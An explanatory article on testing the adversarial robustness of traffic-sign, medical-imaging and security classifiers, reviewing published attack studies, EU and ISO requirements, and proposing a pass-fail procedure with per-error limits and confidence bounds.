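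A road-sign classifier's most dangerous errors are missing a stop sign and reading a low speed limit as a high one. Cars usually read signs with the camera alone, so other sensors can't correct a wrong label.

Tadessa, Iyangar and Chowdhury (2025), in *Evaluating the Impact of Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classification*, ran a sweep on LISA, a set of US road signs filmed from a car. They trained a small convolutional network on 47 classes and measured its accuracy under FGSM and PGD:

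| Budget ε | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.93% | 84.93% |
| 0.05 | not tested | 12.40% |
| 0.10 | 17.26% | 5.19% |
| 0.15 | not tested | 4.46% |
| 0.20 | 11.26% | 4.21% |
| 0.30 | 9.48% | 4.21% |
| 0.60 | 7.29% | not tested |

Nearly all of the decline in accuracy happens below the smallest budget Tadessa and colleagues tested. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, that budget of 0.05 is almost 13 brightness levels, so the table doesn't show how the network behaves at 2/255 or 4/255. PGD took ten steps of 0.02 and could move a pixel by at most 0.20 from its starting value, which probably explains why the results at 0.20 and 0.30 are identical. The paper gives no results by class, so readers can't tell how many stop signs the network classified as speed limit signs. The network also misclassified 15% of signs before any attack, which alone would rule it out for most uses.

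Gao, Wen and Machida (2025), in *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting*, come closer to measuring the dangerous errors. They used GTSRB, a German traffic sign dataset with 43 classes, and assigned a severity level to every possible confusion between classes. Level 0 means no safety risk, level 1 a minor effect and level 2 a possible serious accident. They tested three networks on 6,315 images, both individually and combined by a vote that weights each network's probabilities by its safety record. "Severe" in this table means level 2.

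| Classifier | Accuracy without attack | Severe errors | Accuracy, PGD at 0.03 | Severe errors | Accuracy, PGD at 0.05 | Severe errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 94.28% | 33 | 46.90% | 539 | 41.62% | 614 |
| VGG16 | 97.34% | 20 | 56.77% | 195 | 51.29% | 310 |
| EfficientNetB0 | 98.16% | 16 | 55.47% | 118 | 51.12% | 169 |
| Weighted vote | 98.35% | 14 | 62.20% | 48 | 62.17% | 48 |

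The networks rank differently by accuracy than by number of severe errors. Under PGD with a perturbation budget of 0.03, VGG16 is slightly more accurate than EfficientNetB0 but makes 195 severe errors, compared with 118 for EfficientNetB0. The choice of attack matters even more. Under FGSM with the same budget, EfficientNetB0 keeps 97.32% accuracy and makes 22 severe errors.

The severity levels are open to dispute. Gao and colleagues assign level 0 to misreading a stop sign as "go right", although a car that made this mistake might not stop. Under PGD at 0.03, about 1,030 of the weighted vote's 2,390 errors are at level 0, so a stricter assessor who raised the level of a few cells in the severity matrix might count many more errors as severe.

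Results for individual signs are rarer. *A Hybrid Defense Method against Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers* (2022) reports them for a defended classifier of US signs under PGD. The classifier recognised 99% of the 35 mph signs but only 73% of the 65 mph signs. At a perturbation budget of 0.1, it sometimes read 65 mph as 55 mph, which is less dangerous than reading a limit as higher, and sometimes read speed limits as pedestrian crossings.

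### From pixels to real signs

An ℓ∞ budget models an attacker who can edit the camera's image, but most people can only alter the road sign itself. A black sticker can change a white area by nearly 255 brightness levels, but it can't alter the background, and it has to keep working as the car approaches. So a classifier that withstands every change of up to 8/255 per pixel may still fail because of a sticker, and a misclassification found at 2/255 may disappear once someone prints the altered sign.

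*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Models* (2017) describes the best-known physical attack, a camouflaged stop sign that a GTSRB classifier mistook for a "speed limit 80" sign from 12 of 15 positions, at distances of 5 to 40 feet. The classifier identified the sign correctly from two of the other positions, both at an angle of 15°, and mistook it for a "keep right" sign from the third. With only 15 trials, the 95% interval for the attack's success rate is about 55% to 93%, and this assumes that the positions are a random sample of the views a passing car would have.

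Later attacks reached commercial systems. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) used a text-to-image model to design altered signs. They succeeded 83.3% of the time on average in physical tests, and up to 97% of the time against the sign readers in two top-selling cars. (The 97% is the best result, not a typical one.)

Infrared light can change what a camera records without changing what people see. *The Spectrum Strikes Back* (2026) simulated a 30 cm infrared display on a sign, and the wrong labels for a 30 km/h sign included higher speed limits. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) chose its dangerous errors before the attack, which is what an acceptance test needs. It defined three scenarios:

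- the car brakes, because the attack turns every other speed limit into the lowest one;
- the car accelerates, because the attack turns every other speed limit into the highest one;
- the car ignores a stop sign, because the attack turns it into a speed limit.

Robustness to one physical change says little about another. MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and Pesé (2026), in *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles*, tested four networks on GTSRB signs altered by light, shadows and printed patches:

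| Network | Unmodified | Light | Shadow | Printed patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 96.0% | 75.8% | 61.4% | 50.4% |
| ResNet-34 | 96.1% | 73.8% | 56.7% | 55.3% |
| Swin-T | 99.5% | 75.6% | 71.1% | 66.9% |
| ViT-B/16 | 99.0% | 71.1% | 68.1% | 58.9% |

ResNet-18 did best under altered light and worst against patches. Compressing its images as JPEGs raised its accuracy by 8.7 points against patches but lowered it by 11.8 against shadows. MohajerAnsari and colleagues' training method, which uses written descriptions of the signs, improved every network against all three attacks. The largest gain on these signs was for ResNet-18 under shadows, where accuracy rose from 61.4% to 73.9%. But they built all the attacks against a different network and reused the altered images on these ones. An attacker who designed the shadow for ResNet-18 would probably do better, so all these accuracies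 are loose upper bounds.

The result also depends on which network is attacked. *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers beyond Standard Baselines* (2024) found that attacks on the networks researchers usually test often couldn't be reproduced on ordinary ones, especially with GTSRB. *Traffic Sign Recognition Under Visual Perturbations* (Khan, Choi and colleagues, 2025) found that networks with a spatial transformer, a component that learns to straighten the image, resisted shadows and light patches best. A published success rate against a different network is therefore weak evidence about the classifier a car will use.

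In a physical test, the tester can draw the same kind of budget curve but measure the budget in a physical unit. For stickers, the budget could be the share of the sign's area they may cover, say 0%, 2%, 5% and 10%. The tester would photograph each altered sign from a fixed set of distances and angles, in several kinds of light, and build a confusion matrix for each budget.

### Medical classifiers

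In cancer screening, the costly error is usually to label a malignant tumour benign, and average accuracy can hide it.

The best-known imaging studies are several years old. *Using Adversarial Images to Assess the Robustness of Deep Learning Models Trained on Diagnostic Images in Oncology* (Joel et al., 2022) tested classifiers for CT scans, mammograms and brain MRI. An adversarial change of about 1/255 per pixel was enough to make them misclassify most images. *Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology* (Ghaffari Laleh et al., 2022) found that convolutional networks for tissue slides were highly vulnerable and vision transformers far more robust.

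In *Universal adversarial attacks on deep neural networks for medical image classification*, Hirano and colleagues (2021) added one fixed pattern to every image given to classifiers for skin cancer, diabetic eye disease and pneumonia. The attacks succeeded more than 80% of the time, including targeted attacks, which try to make the classifier choose a specific wrong label. Targeted attacks can therefore directly measure how vulnerable a classifier is to the more harmful kind of error.

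Fixed patterns make an attack easier because the attacker doesn't need to compute a new perturbation for each patient. The attacker must still edit the image file between the scanner and the classifier, since a patient can't produce a chosen pattern of pixel changes by lying differently in the machine. Someone who submits scans to an insurer has the chance to edit them first, and Eniolade (2026), in *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors*, cites insurance fraud as a motive for attacking medical classifiers. Tampering is therefore more plausible for automated claims than for routine care.

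Accidental changes need a separate test, because a different scanner, radiation dose or reconstruction program can alter an image by much more than 1/255, and in patterns that no small ℓ∞ budget covers. If the same patients have been scanned more than once, the tester can check how often the classifier's label changes between scans.

Eniolade's own test uses tables of patient data instead of images. One dataset describes breast tumours, and the other is used to predict deaths in intensive care. The test combines four results into a "Security Posture Score": resistance to FGSM, resistance to a black-box attack that moves towards the decision boundary, protection of the training data, and how closely the predicted probabilities match real outcomes. The reference scores for six combinations of data and model range from 55.60 to 90.41.

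A score like this isn't enough to judge whether a classifier is safe. Because it is a weighted sum, a model can become easier to attack and still score higher if its predicted probabilities improve enough. The FGSM part measures how well the model ranks patients by risk, not how many malignant cases it would label benign at a clinic's threshold. Eniolade acknowledges that the score's weights and thresholds have not been independently validated.

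### Phishing and network traffic

For a security classifier, the more serious error is to let an attack through. In *Empirical Analysis of Adversarial Robustness and Explainability Drift in Cybersecurity Classifiers*, Rajhans and Khawarey (2026) trained small neural networks on 11,000 web addresses with 30 features and on 175,000 network records with 42 features. They attacked the networks with FGSM and PGD at ten ℓ∞ budgets from 0 to 0.3, in standardised units.

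The phishing classifier started at 91% accuracy. At a budget of 0.3, its accuracy fell to 30% under FGSM but only to about 72% under PGD. Rajhans and Khawarey attribute PGD's weakness to how its projection interacts with standardised features. A simpler explanation is that PGD took ten steps of 0.01, so it could move each feature by at most 0.10, a third of the largest budget, while FGSM used all of it. The PGD results therefore fail the check that an iterative attack should be at least as strong as a single-step one, and are not evidence that the classifier is robust.

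One of the reported summary results is also impossible for a properly pooled budget curve. After adversarial training, the network-traffic classifier had 73% accuracy on unmodified data, but the normalised area under its PGD curve was 0.92. That area is the average accuracy across perturbation budgets, and accuracy on a pooled curve can't rise as the budget grows, so the area can't exceed 0.73.

The paper's curves combine both types of error, so they don't show how many phishing pages the classifier would label legitimate. For the network data, the paper reports a recall of 68% under FGSM at a budget of 0.1 but doesn't report recall without FGSM, so a reader can't tell how many of the misses FGSM caused.

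The perturbations also correspond poorly to anything a phisher could do. A yes-or-no feature, such as whether a page has an insecure form, has a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so a budget of 0.3 standard deviations can change it by at most 0.15. No real page could produce that change, because the feature can only be 0 or 1. An attacker can easily remove the form, but that changes the feature by at least two standard deviations, well outside the sweep. The threat model therefore excludes the only change an attacker can make to a yes-or-no feature, although Rajhans and Khawarey call it a realistic upper bound on what an attacker can do.

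Ajmal and colleagues measured the more harmful kind of error by counting attack samples that their quantum detectors relabelled as benign. They also tested one detector on real hardware. At a perturbation budget of 0.50, altered inputs prepared in simulation fooled the detector on an IBM quantum processor in 74% of 50 cases (95% interval 60% to 84%), compared with the 70% predicted by simulation. The attack therefore carried over from the simulator to the processor, but they altered mathematical combinations of the traffic features, so the test did not show that anyone could send the corresponding traffic.

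### What laws and standards require

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Providers have to state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and how they measured this. Where appropriate, they also have to take measures against adversarial examples. The article doesn't specify a perturbation budget, which attacks to test against, or a minimum accuracy.

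These duties don't apply yet, because an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July 2026 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses the Act lists, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

The Act as adopted in 2024 treats the three fields differently. A medical device generally counts as high-risk if an outside body has to assess it. Cars have their own approval rules, so Article 15 affects a road-sign classifier only indirectly, through later vehicle legislation. Under the Act's introductory text, components used solely for cybersecurity shouldn't count as safety components of critical infrastructure, so many malware detectors probably fall outside the high-risk rules.

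In 2025, NIST published a voluntary taxonomy that gives developers and testers common names for attacks. It calls attacks on the inputs of a finished classifier *evasion*, and distinguishes evasion from attacks that corrupt the training data or extract private information.

ISO/IEC 24029 is an international series on the robustness of neural networks. Part 1 (2021) classifies assessment methods as statistical, formal or empirical. Part 2 (2023) explains how to use formal methods, which prove that a network has a stated property.

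None of these texts sets a numerical threshold for robustness, so the organisation that deploys or approves the classifier has to choose one and justify the choice.

### A procedure for the verdict

1. **Freeze the system.** Record the exact version, including preprocessing, decision thresholds and any voting between models.
2. **Fix the budget.** State the norm, the unit and the reason why an attacker or the environment could cause a change of this size.
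3. **List the dangerous pairs.** For each pair, name the true class and the wrong label, such as "stop" read as "speed limit".
4. **Set a limit for each pair.** This is the largest acceptable share of the true class that can receive the wrong label at the verdict budget.
5. **Run the attacks.** Aim a targeted attack at each pair and run untargeted attacks as well. Count inputs that the classifier misreads without any attack.
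6. **Compare the upper confidence bound with the limit.** The classifier passes only if the bound is at or below the limit for every pair.
7. **Apply the sanity checks.** If the attack fails one, the pass is void.
8. **Repeat the test after every change to the system.**

The tester should write down the first four steps, with a date, before seeing any results.

A limit can come from the harm that the error would cause. Suppose one misread stop sign in 50 leads to a crash, and the organisation will accept at most one crash per 5,000 attacked signs. The largest acceptable flip rate is then

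(1/5,000) / (1/50) = 1%.

Both inputs are hard to estimate, but writing them down lets others check and dispute them, which they can't do when given only a limit of 1%.

The limit determines how many images the test needs. The table shows the smallest number of images of the true class at which the one-sided 95% upper bound doesn't exceed the limit:

| Flips found | Images needed for a 5% limit | Images needed for a 1% limit |
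|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |
| 5 | 208 | 1,049 |

These numbers apply only if the images are independent. LISA consists of video frames, and thirty frames of one stop sign provide much less information than single frames of thirty different signs. If the images are related, the tester should count signs or patients instead of images.

Testing ten pairs doesn't require a stricter bound for each one, because the classifier has to pass all ten. If even one pair is truly above its limit, the chance that sampling error lets the classifier pass is at most 5%. The correction for multiple comparisons that statisticians often recommend applies when a single success among many tests is enough.

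The confidence bound doesn't cover flips that the attack missed, so the sanity checks can overturn a pass. A failure stands even if the attack was weak, as long as the perturbations were inside the budget, because a better attack will find at least as many dangerous errors. When the measured rate is below the limit but the upper bound is above it, the verdict is "undecided", and the tester needs more images.

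If the stakes justify the extra work, the organisation can require a certificate for the dangerous pairs. The tester then counts every input without a proof as a possible flip, so the result no longer depends on the attack's strength.

The retest should cover changes that seem harmless, such as new hardware or lower numerical precision. When Ajmal and colleagues added simulated device noise, their detector's average accuracy fell only from 89.2% to 88.2%, but the attack success rate at a budget of 0.30 rose from 33.3% to 53.3%. The size of that increase is uncertain with about 60 samples, but a check of ordinary accuracy would have missed it.

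Developers who retrain a classifier after studying its failures should test it on new images, since they may have fixed only the failures they saw. Repeating a test can be inexpensive. Eniolade asked AI agents to program and run the clinical audit from a written specification. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed all 18 runs for a total of $12 and GPT-4.1 completed all 18 for $8, while GPT-4o completed 11. But the agents followed fixed instructions with known answers, so their success doesn't show that they could design an adaptive attack.

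### Applying the procedure to a published study

Gao and colleagues give more information about dangerous errors than most studies, so their results are a fair test of the procedure. They set no limits on error rates, so suppose an assessor had decided in advance that the classifier may make severe errors on at most 1% of all images at a perturbation budget of 0.03.

EfficientNetB0 fails because it made 118 severe errors on 6,315 images (1.9%), which is further above the limit than sampling error can plausibly explain. The weighted vote made 48 severe errors (0.76%). The upper bound on its severe error rate is about 0.97%, so it passes narrowly if the attack was sound.

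There is good reason to doubt that. Raising the perturbation budget from 0.03 to 0.05 lowered EfficientNetB0's accuracy by more than four points but lowered the vote's accuracy by only 0.03 points, or about two images. An attack aimed at the vote should have become more effective with a budget two-thirds larger.

In another of Gao and colleagues' voting schemes, each network casts its whole weight for one label. EfficientNetB0 had a weight of 0.573 on an earlier split of the data, which is more than half, so its label should always win. Without an attack, the scheme's results match EfficientNetB0's exactly. Under PGD at 0.03, however, the scheme scores 60.74% and EfficientNetB0 alone scores 55.47%. Gao and colleagues therefore apparently didn't test the voting schemes on the images that PGD had altered to fool EfficientNetB0. They also don't describe an attack on the vote as a whole, which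 a white-box attacker would certainly try.

PGD's ten steps also add up to exactly 2ε, which leaves no extra distance for changes of direction. The study didn't run PGD with more steps or test a perturbation budget large enough to bring accuracy to zero, so under the procedure the voting ensemble's pass doesn't count. The ensemble may still be safer than its members, but the experiment can't establish by how much.

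The limit in this trial covers all severe errors together, but the procedure requires a limit for each pair. The published totals don't show how many of the vote's 48 severe errors were stop signs read as speed limits. The full GTSRB test set has 270 stop signs, so a random half has about 135, and the error rate for that pair could be anywhere from zero to about 36%.

Even if none of the 135 stop signs flipped, the upper bound on the flip rate would be about 2.2%, so this test set is too small to show that the pair meets a 1% limit. Gao and colleagues presumably built confusion matrices to count errors by severity. Publishing them would show how the untargeted errors were distributed, but not how many stop signs a targeted attack could get misclassified as speed limits.

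### What a test report must contain

An outsider should be able to recompute the verdict and look for missed flips. This requires:

- the exact version of the system, and either its parameters or a way to query it;
- the test images or their identifiers, with the number in each class and the number of distinct signs, patients or devices behind them;
- the norm, the budgets and the unit, including any standardisation;
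- each attack's loss, step size, steps, restarts and software version, and whether it attacked the whole system;
- the dangerous pairs, their limits and the reasons for them, with proof of the date on which the tester fixed them;
- a confusion matrix in raw counts for each attack and budget, including zero, and the targeted results for each dangerous pair;
- each attack's own accuracy at every budget, before pooling;
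- the result of every sanity check, including the failed ones;
- for each input, the smallest perturbation found, its size and the new label, with the altered input itself where privacy and security allow.

Raw counts are especially useful because readers can use them to catch mistakes. Gao and colleagues' safety score of 77.93% for the weighted vote follows from 48 severe and 1,308 minor errors on 6,315 images, so anyone can confirm it or recalculate it with different weights. Readers can't check Rajhans and Khawarey's area of 0.92 this way. They can see that it conflicts with the accuracy of 73%, but can't find out which budget produced the mistake.
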